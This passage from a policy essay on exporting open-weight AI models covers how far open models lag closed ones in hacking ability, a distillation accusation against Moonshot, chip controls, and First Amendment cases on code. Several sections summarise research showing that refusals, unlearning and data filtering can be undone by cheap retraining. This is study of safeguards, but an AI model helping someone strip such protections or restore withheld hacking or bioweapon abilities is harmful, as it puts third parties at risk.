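| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
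| Lyptus | Hacking, by length of task | Open models generally | 5.7 months |
| LessWrong analysis | 9 public tests | Open models generally | 4–6 months |
| LessWrong analysis | 8 private tests | Open models generally | 8–10 months |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of dates. When Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's count. Nobody released a better open-weight model in the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93. UK AISI compared release dates, so its figures don't grow in this way. Raschka also found that the lag at release varied widely between models, with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

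The lag also depends on when a closed model is considered released. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. The public got Fable 5 in June. The lag is about two months longer if measured from April rather than June, and developers may have had similar models internally before either date.

Open models also look several months closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones. This is probably because developers can train on the public questions and answers, deliberately or not, though the two groups of tests also cover different abilities.

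Even within hacking, a model can match a rival at one task and be well behind it at another. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the company's own scores for GLM-5.3. On a test of finding vulnerabilities, it scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working attack, it scored 54.4%, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

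The general and hacking figures may therefore differ partly because developers have different priorities. Coding ability attracts customers, but skill at attacking software is a liability for some companies. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. A lag on hacking tests does not always mean the developer could not have done better.

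UK AISI's and Epoch AI's figures for hacking overlap, but the two organisations tested different models against different targets. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. By October, an open-weight model near the frontier had to compete with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April whose gains UK AISI counted among the largest it had seen. UK AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would make similar gains.

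The measures together show no clear trend. UK AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's studies, puts the lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Lyptus estimates that since 2024 the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months. It also estimates that open models lag the best closed ones by 5.7 months, so they can complete tasks about half as long.

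### What Kimi K3 could and could not do

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the most detailed test of a suspected copy in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. The results are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The institutes used two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and records how far it gets towards a complete attack. The last stage is *arbitrary code execution*, where the attacker can make the target run any program. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

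| | Kimi K3 | Best closed US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average | 0 |
| Average progress through the network, out of 32 steps | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |

The code-execution row combines the institutes' report with The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which gives GLM-5.2's result. K3 failed all 41 attempts, which is unlikely to be bad luck. If the attempts were independent, then by a common rule of thumb this result would be surprising for a model with a true success rate above 3/41, or about 7%. The best closed models succeeded about half the time.

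K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone first gave it access to the network and told it to attack. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would usually be harder to attack.

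The institutes switched off the closed models' hosted safeguards for these tests because they wanted to measure what the models could do. An ordinary customer would have met more refusals. This is the right comparison for judging how much of a closed model's ability Moonshot had reproduced, but not for judging which model was more useful to a criminal, since K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

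The assessment was also preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the institutes to a selection of their tests, and they based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

K3 was weak at writing exploits, but another open-weight model was soon better at it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and in September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits without human help. Five months earlier, Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as the first model to do this. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI got a similar result in October. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

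Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and "every gain comes from post-training", according to a company statement quoted by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Post-training is the further training that follows a model's initial training on a huge quantity of text. The British and American institutes had measured GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench. If Z.ai's own figure of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 is comparable, the company more than doubled the score in about two months without repeating the initial training. Z.ai has not shown that the extra training was cheap, but a company that already has a strong base model can evidently add a withheld ability much faster than it can build a new model.

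### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot in a social-media post of building K3 by distilling Fable, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. He also said that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", in breach of US export controls. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports that the US government threatened sanctions.

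China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, available through CSET). The US government does not object to distillation itself. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios calls legitimate distillation vital to open innovation when developers use it to make smaller, more efficient models.

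The dates limit how much Moonshot could have taken from Fable. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, Anthropic switched it off after the government's order of 12 June, and foreign users regained access on 1 July. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so the public abroad had been able to use Fable for less than three weeks by then. A well-organised company could collect many answers in that time, but it could use them only at the end of K3's development. Most of K3's ability must have come from Moonshot's own work or earlier models.

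K3 was also not as good as Fable. When its weights came out on 27 July, it was level with a closed model from late April by Raschka's index, a lag of 95 days. Distillation could have brought it to that level faster, but K3 would not have needed Fable to reach a score that older models had already reached.

The Decoder suggests that K3's poor hacking results support the accusation. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with hacking, so a company that distilled its models would collect few good answers on the subject. Its copy would have strong general abilities but be weak at hacking, as K3 was. This is plausible, but Moonshot could have got the same results by concentrating on coding and office work, so the tests don't show which explanation is right.

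If The Decoder is right, safeguards on a hosted model partly protect it against copying. The protection is probably temporary, because Moonshot would have had no reason to reduce K3.1 Pro's exploit-writing ability in October if the model had none.

Developers have other defences against distillation. They check who their customers are, and they look for and close accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions. They can also hide a model's detailed reasoning, which is more useful for training than the final answer alone. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre where companies could share information about threats, partly to counter "adversarial data distillation", as Fudan University notes in an article on American policy.

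None of these measures can stop distillation completely, because a hosted service has to give good answers to paying customers, and a distiller can pose as many ordinary customers at once. The measures make distillation slower and more expensive, and the distiller may have to settle for fewer answers.

### Chips as the scarce input

Kratsios's other accusation, about the chips in Thailand, concerns computing power, which Moonshot cannot get by asking a model questions. American rules had stopped Chinese companies from importing the best Nvidia chips, but a company could still use them remotely in somebody else's data centre abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close this route. As the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that supplies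 significant computing power to Chinese companies.

The rule is too recent for its effect to show in the lag figures. But a company with fewer chips may release new models less often, which alone would lengthen the lag.

By Raschka's method, the lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Over a whole cycle, therefore:

average lag = lag at release + half the time between releases

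Moonshot's last two models were 95 and 64 days behind the frontier when it released their weights, and the releases were 100 days apart. At that pace, the lag averaged over time would be about 130 days. If the time between releases doubled, the average would be about 180 days, assuming each new model came as close to the frontier as before. The lag could be longer, because a developer with fewer chips would probably also produce weaker models. But other open-weight developers could fill the gaps between Moonshot's releases if they had enough chips.

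Falling costs work against such controls. UK AISI compared the cost of running two models with similar hacking ability on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28.

These are advertised prices for running a model, and the cost of training one may fall at a different rate. But cheaper running also makes much of post-training cheaper, because the model repeatedly attempts similar kinds of task and learns from its successes. Smaller models have also been catching up with older large ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

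The newest models are getting more expensive, while any particular older model is getting cheaper to match. Chip controls can make it hard to keep up with the newest models, but they are less likely to block a given ability for long, because the number of chips needed for it keeps shrinking.

### How much difference the cost makes

Cost affects who can rebuild a model more than how long it takes. Young restored Kerberos in about eight months with very little money. About five months after Mythos Preview, Z.ai had a model that could also build complete exploits, though less reliably, but this took a company's staff and chips. A lone programmer in Young's position could not have done it, nor could most governments.

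The Kerberos parallel fails in this respect. The American government could not have stopped every competent programmer in the world from implementing DES, but only a few companies can train a model close to the frontier, and they depend on chips that a government has some chance of controlling. The parallel holds again once one of those companies publishes its weights, because everyone else can then get the model without paying for the training, just as foreign universities got Young's work by downloading it.

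Another difference is that DES did not change, so Young had caught up for good once his routines matched MIT's. Developers of closed models keep improving them, so a rival can stay several months behind indefinitely while still acquiring each ability in turn. A government might therefore help its own companies keep a lead for years. But the record on exploit writing suggests that it can keep a particular ability from everyone abroad for less than a year, unless the new chip rule slows Chinese developers more than earlier controls did.

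## Do removed abilities and safeguards last after release?

Training a rival to Fable takes thousands of chips, but someone who has a reduced version of a model only has to add what is missing. A developer who wants to release an AI "Bones", a model without one dangerous ability, has to change the training because they cannot delete a library as MIT did.

### Three kinds of withholding

Developers can withhold an ability at different stages:

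- *Data filtering* comes before training. The developer removes documents on a subject, and the model never learns it.
- *Suppression*, which researchers usually call unlearning, comes afterwards. The developer trains the finished model further until it performs badly on the subject.
- *Refusal training* teaches the model to decline certain requests, although it could answer them.

| | What stays in the weights | What an outsider must supply | Nearest Kerberos case |
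|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Little about the subject | The missing knowledge, as training data, and the computing power to train on it | Bones |
| Suppression | Much of the knowledge, which the model no longer uses normally | A short round of training, sometimes on unrelated text | Digital's programs, which contained DES that customers could not call |
| Refusal training | All of the knowledge | A change of habit, with no new knowledge | The full Kerberos source with NOENCRYPTION switched on |

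A model that lacks some knowledge and a model that has it but fails to use it both give poor answers, so ordinary tests may not distinguish between them. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places most of the common suppression methods at the shallowest of its three levels, where the model no longer gives the answers but may still have the knowledge.

Researchers therefore try to bring the ability back, and count how much training that takes. Let ℓ(n) be the model's prediction error on text about the withheld subject after n tokens of further training, and ℓ<sub>0</sub> the error of a similar model that had all the training data. A common measure of resistance is

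R = the smallest n for which ℓ(n) ≤ ℓ<sub>0</sub>

### "Deep Ignorance"

The best-known experiment on filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. Before training, they flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list connected with biological threats. Their strictest filter removed all flagged documents, between 8% and 10% of the total. A milder one used a second program to review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

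The team tested the models on published questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Some questions are easy to guess (always choosing the longest answer scores 46%), so the team dropped those that other models could answer from the choices alone. On the stricter form of the test, which doesn't show the model the choices side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general subjects.

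The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with 305 million tokens of scientific text on it. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights), more than ten times as long as the best suppression methods had lasted. Further training on unrelated text also quickly undid the suppression, but it taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats. This is good evidence for treating filtering and suppression as different things, since unrelated text can only revive knowledge a model already has.

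Ten thousand steps is still not many, and the attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single attack costs about $50 and conclude that anyone with suitable data could reverse the filtering for under $100. This goes a little further than the experiment, since O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance up to 10,000 steps, not full recovery. But they agree that a longer attack would cost little more.

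The researchers who ran the attack expect the data to be harder to get than the chips. They used 24,453 documents from a collection that, together with its tests, had cost other researchers over $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

### What filtering does not prevent

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they were given each abstract with its question. A language model can make some use of a textbook without any change to its weights, unlike Bones, which could not use a copy of the DES standard.

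This may matter less because a person who can find the right paper can also read it. But an expert searches better than a novice, and the same may be true of models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no direct test of this on large models (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). Suppression did make the models worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. No combination of the two withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

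Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on habits. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, it was sometimes easier to get the resulting models to produce toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model can be abusive without knowing precise facts, whereas a technical fact comes from a small number of documents. According to Casper and colleagues, the effect of filtering tends to last when it removes a whole scientific field, but not when it removes a narrow topic. They consider it an open question whether filtering can remove the ability to attack software without also removing the ability to defend it. The strongest evidence for filtering therefore does not cover hacking, the apparent reason for the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

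### Stronger filters in 2026

Filtering training data by whole documents discards harmless text and leaves dangerous sentences in the documents that are kept. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

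The factor of 7,000 describes how inefficiently the model learned medicine from text mostly about other things. An attacker who trains directly on medical papers needs far less training to restore the knowledge. Restoring it this way took 13 times as much text as undoing a standard suppression method. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much. That is a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues had found, perhaps because the two teams used different subjects, models and tests.

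Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the data and also suppressed medical knowledge throughout the original training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step on medical text in the opposite direction. In simplified form:

- ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(permitted text)
- suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(medical text)

Here θ is the model's weights, ∇ℓ is the direction of change that increases the prediction error fastest, η sets the step size, and c makes the suppression steps larger. The ordinary steps make the model better at predicting permitted text, and the suppression steps make it worse at predicting medical text.

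The largest model tested, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million with filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone was only threefold for the smallest model but grew with each increase in size, which is encouraging for protecting larger models. But 2.09 million tokens is roughly the length of 15 to 20 novels, and medical papers are easy to find.

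Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied models that predict the properties of proteins. They removed viral proteins from the training data, then measured what it cost to restore the lost performance. Doing so for their largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, took at most 20 hours on one H100 chip, or about $80. The data cost nothing extra, because most of it is in public databases.

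| | Subject withheld | Original training, in tokens | Further training, in tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 550 billion | 305 million (resisted) | 0.06% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | Medicine | About 21 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | Medicine | About 21 billion | 2.09 million | 0.01% |
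| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 315 billion | Up to 1.4 billion | 0.4% |

The teams used different tests, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. But in each row, the addition is small compared with the original training. As with eBones, the original developer had done nearly all the work.

Recovery may cost more for larger models. In the protein experiments, the computing power needed for recovery grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters between the two largest model sizes. If that continued, restoring a model a thousand times larger would cost about $80,000. This is a guess extrapolated far beyond two data points, but even that cost would stop only people with little money.

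### Suppression and refusals

Methods that suppress a model's abilities after training have a much worse record. Their inventors often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of retraining. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same methods, the best last for several hundred steps and many fail within dozens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats their estimate. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

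People who have a model's weights can also remove its refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found this for all 21 open-weight models it tested, including five with extra defences.

### How dangerous could OpenAI make its own model?

Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so a developer has to test the model without them before releasing the weights. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues removed the refusals and then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker who had expert staff and at least a million dollars for computing but could not train such a model from scratch.

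They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

- **Biology.** The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. On four outside tests it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model.
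- **Hacking.** The extra training made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the retrained model did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, but it had retrained the model with its best methods, which few attackers could match.

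The hacking result may not apply to newer models, because attackers can start from a more capable general model. Wallace and colleagues thought the extra training had failed because gpt-oss managed its time and tools badly, not because it lacked knowledge of hacking. A year later, Z.ai apparently more than doubled a model's score at writing exploits through post-training alone.

OpenAI also reduced several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss. The model nevertheless did as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. Halving the data on a subject seems to do little, whereas removing nearly all of it worked in *Deep Ignorance*.

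OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to the danger because other open-weight models were already about as capable. It probably underestimated those models, since it had not given them the same extra training, which if anything strengthens its argument. But developers can make the same argument for every release. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

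Few developers publish such tests. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported retraining it to be harmful as a test before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this worst-case test as necessary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies a "key evidence gap" about how well safeguards hold up against real attackers.

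### Building a model with a removable part

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with removable parts, somewhat like Kerberos's separate encryption library. The researchers add small modules to the network and train each one to specialise in a subject, such as virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics. Removing a module removes most of the model's ability in that subject, and the remaining model behaves roughly like one whose developer had filtered the subject out of the training data.

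This is the closest AI equivalent of Bones. A developer could keep the complete model for approved users and publish a version without the restricted module. Otherwise it would have to train a separate model for each combination of abilities, which would cost five times as much in the team's example of five versions. To restore the missing ability, an outsider would presumably have to retrain the published version much as they would a filtered model, unless the module leaked. A leaked module would restore the ability by itself, as Young's patch and DES library together restored encryption to Bones.

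A developer could also publish only some of a model's layers and run the rest on its own server. Users could not run the whole model themselves, so this is not really an open-weight release. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct a small private portion of a small model, but nobody knows how much harder this is for a large one.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is already somewhat like Bones because its ability to write exploits has been reduced. If Moonshot reduced it after the main training, the track record of methods for suppressing abilities suggests that others could restore it quickly.

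### The inversion

Encryption protected the people who used Kerberos. The export rule made MIT remove it, and Young put it back. The reverse can happen with an open-weight model, where the developer includes refusals as a protection and the user may remove them.

The difference is that encryption protects the user, while a model's refusals protect other people from the user. A university that ran eBones wanted its own passwords and mail to be safe, so it had good reason to keep the encryption working. A company that offers a chatbot to the public may want to keep the refusals to protect its reputation, but someone planning an attack does not.

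Removing a protection is also easier than adding one. MIT could strip out the calls to DES automatically, but Young had to restore them, which was slow. With a model's refusals, the developer has the harder job, because it must build them in carefully and an outsider only has to damage them.

Filtering an ability out of a model resembles removing DES from Kerberos. The US government considered DES dangerous because it hindered eavesdropping. A developer that filters out virology is also withholding a dangerous ability, and an outsider has to add it, as Young added DES. An AI export policy can therefore resemble the Kerberos case or reverse it, depending on whether it requires developers to leave out an ability or add a safeguard.

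### A rule that requires safeguards

If a government allowed developers to export open weights only when the model had safeguards, the simplest approach would be to test the model as released. Gilmore thought the NSA would judge authentication software this way. Any developer could pass by training the model to refuse, so passing would be little evidence of how dangerous the model was. As released, gpt-oss scored zero on one of OpenAI's biology tests because it refused to answer, but after extra training it scored above the human experts.

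The government could also require safeguards that nobody can remove. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, considers this technically infeasible because users run the model on their own machines. Casper and colleagues agree that enough retraining can undo any safeguard. A developer could comply only by withholding the weights, so the rule would amount to a ban on open release.

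The duty could instead fall on whoever downloads the model, but this would not deter anyone who already intended to break the law. Some honest users would also breach it by accident, because fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its safeguards.

A more workable rule would specify how much tampering a model must withstand. An evaluator might spend a million dollars, roughly the budget OpenAI imagined, on retraining the model and then check whether it became dangerous. The choice of attack would matter a lot, because a safeguard that resists one method may fail against another. The government would also need a wide margin, because training gets cheaper and nobody can recall a model after its release. A model that barely passed this year could fail the same test next year.

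Such a rule would push developers to use filtering or removable modules instead of refusals. De Gregorio likewise prefers controls on specific dangerous abilities to controls on whole models. Removing an ability would also deprive foreign users of its legitimate uses. It can also make a model worse at related subjects, as happened to some extent with biology when Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medicine.

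Requiring models to refuse harmful requests would still have some effect, since not everyone will bother to remove the refusals. Commey (2026) assumes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that skilled attackers remove the safeguards but that casual misusers may be deterred.

Whether a filtering rule works would also depend on data that the model's developer does not control. Maiwald and colleagues suggest restricting access to the most sensitive biological data, because their models learned little about a family of viruses from data on other families. This could work for research that is unpublished or held by a few laboratories, but it cannot work for information that is already widely published, as DES was when MIT removed it from Kerberos.

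## Can export law reach weights that anyone can download?

US export rules generally don't restrict published software. In the 1990s the government restricted encryption software even when it was published, and it could try to do the same with model weights. Whether the courts would allow this depends partly on three cases that Americans brought against the encryption controls.

### Karn: a book and a diskette

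On 12 February 1994, eleven days after the State Department ruled that Bones belonged under Commerce, Phil Karn asked the department whether it had jurisdiction over Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which includes printed source code for a number of ciphers. The department replied that it did not. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, including DES, and the department classed the diskette as a munition.

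In a letter to Karn that May, the State Department (1994) explained that the diskette was not an exact copy of the printed code. Each program had its own file, which a user could easily compile, and the department called this "certainly an added value" to anyone building encryption into a product. The department had given no reasons when it cleared Bones, but the letter suggests that it considered how much work the recipient still had to do, which for Bones was quite a lot.

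Karn sued after two failed appeals within the department. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government. Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the department placed on the Munitions List, so he considered only Karn's constitutional claims. He assumed, without deciding, that the source code was speech, and applied a test that the Supreme Court had used in 1968 to uphold a ban on burning draft cards. Under this test, a restriction whose purpose is unrelated to suppressing ideas is lawful if it serves an important government interest and limits speech no more than necessary.

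Richey accepted that the government wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from encrypting their messages and that it did not object to any idea on the diskette. Karn pointed out that people abroad could already get the same ciphers. Richey answered that the president had decided to control them anyway, and that courts should not second-guess foreign policy. He also found it rational to treat the book differently from the diskette, because typing or scanning the printed code takes time.

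In 1997 an appeals court sent the case back to the trial court, after the government had moved encryption export controls to the Commerce Department. One trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, so *Karn* has little formal authority today. The distinction between book and diskette would not help an AI developer either, because even at 5,000 numbers a page, Kimi K3's weights would fill about 560 million pages.

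### Bernstein: a licence to publish

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in a paper and in two short programs, and later in English instructions for programmers. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of these. It exempted the paper in 1995, after he sued.

Like Bones, Snuffle was incomplete. It could not encrypt anything until someone added a *hash function*, a routine that turns any input into a short output of fixed length. The export rules did not cover hash functions, and Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to show how easily one could be turned into a cipher. The department classed his source code as a munition even though the hash function was missing. That classification is stronger evidence than the exporters' messages that Kohl was right to remove the calls to DES from Bones. The comparison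 is imperfect, since Snuffle was meant to keep messages secret and Kerberos mainly checked identities.

In May 1999 two of three appeal judges ruled for Bernstein in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). They held that the licence requirement was a *prior restraint*, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Courts accept such rules only with strong safeguards. The Supreme Court had listed three in an earlier case:

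- The official must decide within a short, fixed time.
- A court must be able to review the decision promptly.
- The government must go to court to suppress the speech, and must prove its case there.

The judges found that the encryption rules failed the first two requirements and did not need to consider the third. Officials had 90 days to decide on a licence or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. An exporter who was refused could not go to court. Officials could also refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion.

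The government argued that source code differs from other writing because it can control a computer. The judges replied that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, as mathematicians use equations, and that its practical use does not remove its protection. They expressly took no position on *object code*, the compiled form that a computer runs, although Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe the court as having denied that object code is speech.

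The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The January 2000 rule on source code came out before the rehearing. McCullagh (2003) reports that a judge dismissed the case in October 2003, after the government said it would no longer try to enforce parts of its regulations. The 1999 opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have continued to cite it.

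### Junger: what source code does

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post his own encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form.

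Junger lost in the trial court, but the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that a court should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for a restriction. The government must show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce the harm "in a direct and material way". The Sixth Circuit did not apply this test to the encryption rules because the government had just changed them, and the trial court had to review the new version first.

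*Junger* is the only one of the three rulings that is still binding, and only on federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Its test could matter a lot for open weights, because a developer could argue that withholding its model prevents no harm if a Chinese model with the same abilities is free to download. Richey, by contrast, would not consider whether foreigners already had the ciphers that Karn wanted to export.

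### Are weights speech?

All three cases concerned source code, which people write and read. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because they serve mainly to make a computer do something. In his example of a toy model, anyone with basic knowledge of the programming language can follow the source code, but even an expert learns nothing from the list of weights without running the model or analysing it with other software. In this respect weights resemble object code more than source code.

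Rozenshtein also uses an objection to *Junger* from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. The Sixth Circuit protected source code because it conveys information about programming. Kerr pointed out that a padlock conveys information about padlocks, and that taking one apart is the best way to learn how it works. If conveying information were enough, nearly everything would be speech. Rozenshtein concedes that scientific data can be just as unreadable as weights and might still deserve protection. He answers that people mostly use weights to run a model, and seldom as a description of anything.

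The best argument on the other side is in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024). Paradis says that a language model's weights are data, and that the instructions are in the separate program that runs the model. The data represent an enormous collection of human writing that people selected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a selection of other people's speech is itself expression. As an example, Paradis says a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC's.

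He does not think it matters that nobody can read weights directly. Nobody can read the pits on a CD or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable either, and the law protects the speech they carry. He would therefore apply *strict scrutiny* to laws on language models, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. He does not make this claim for models of proteins or the game of Go.

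The comparison with a CD is weaker than it looks, because a CD player plays back the song someone recorded, whereas a model produces new text that its developer may never have imagined. Paradis acknowledges this difference but sees no basis for the distinction in existing law. His view would also, oddly, give the government more freedom to control the program that runs a model, which is small and easy to replace, than the weights, which contain the abilities the government is worried about.

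Even if weights are speech, whether the government can restrict them depends largely on its reason for doing so. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions on code, including source code, when they target what the code does. A control on models that can write working attacks on software would be this kind of restriction. Banning a Chinese model for its answers about Taiwan would target ideas and be much harder to defend.

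The argument resumed after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, when some people claimed that the First Amendment protects AI models themselves. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, an essay on LessWrong, responds that code is technically speech, but so are many other things that governments regulate.

A recent case may bring the question to the Supreme Court. Defense Distributed, which publishes designs for 3D-printed firearms, challenged a New Jersey law that restricts them, and lost in the Third Circuit in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) explains that the court accepted that code can be protected speech, but found that the company had not given enough facts to show that its own code was expressive. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked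 the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates "without more". A developer of open weights would have trouble under the Third Circuit's approach, because it would have to show what a file of numbers expresses. Even if Defense Distributed won, the developer would still need to persuade a court that weights communicate anything.

Papers that explain how to train a model have a much stronger claim to First Amendment protection than the weights do. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect courts to treat secrecy orders on AI research as a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The government could therefore find it easier to stop a company from releasing weights than from publishing its methods, which anyone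 with enough chips could try to follow.

### Licensing with safeguards

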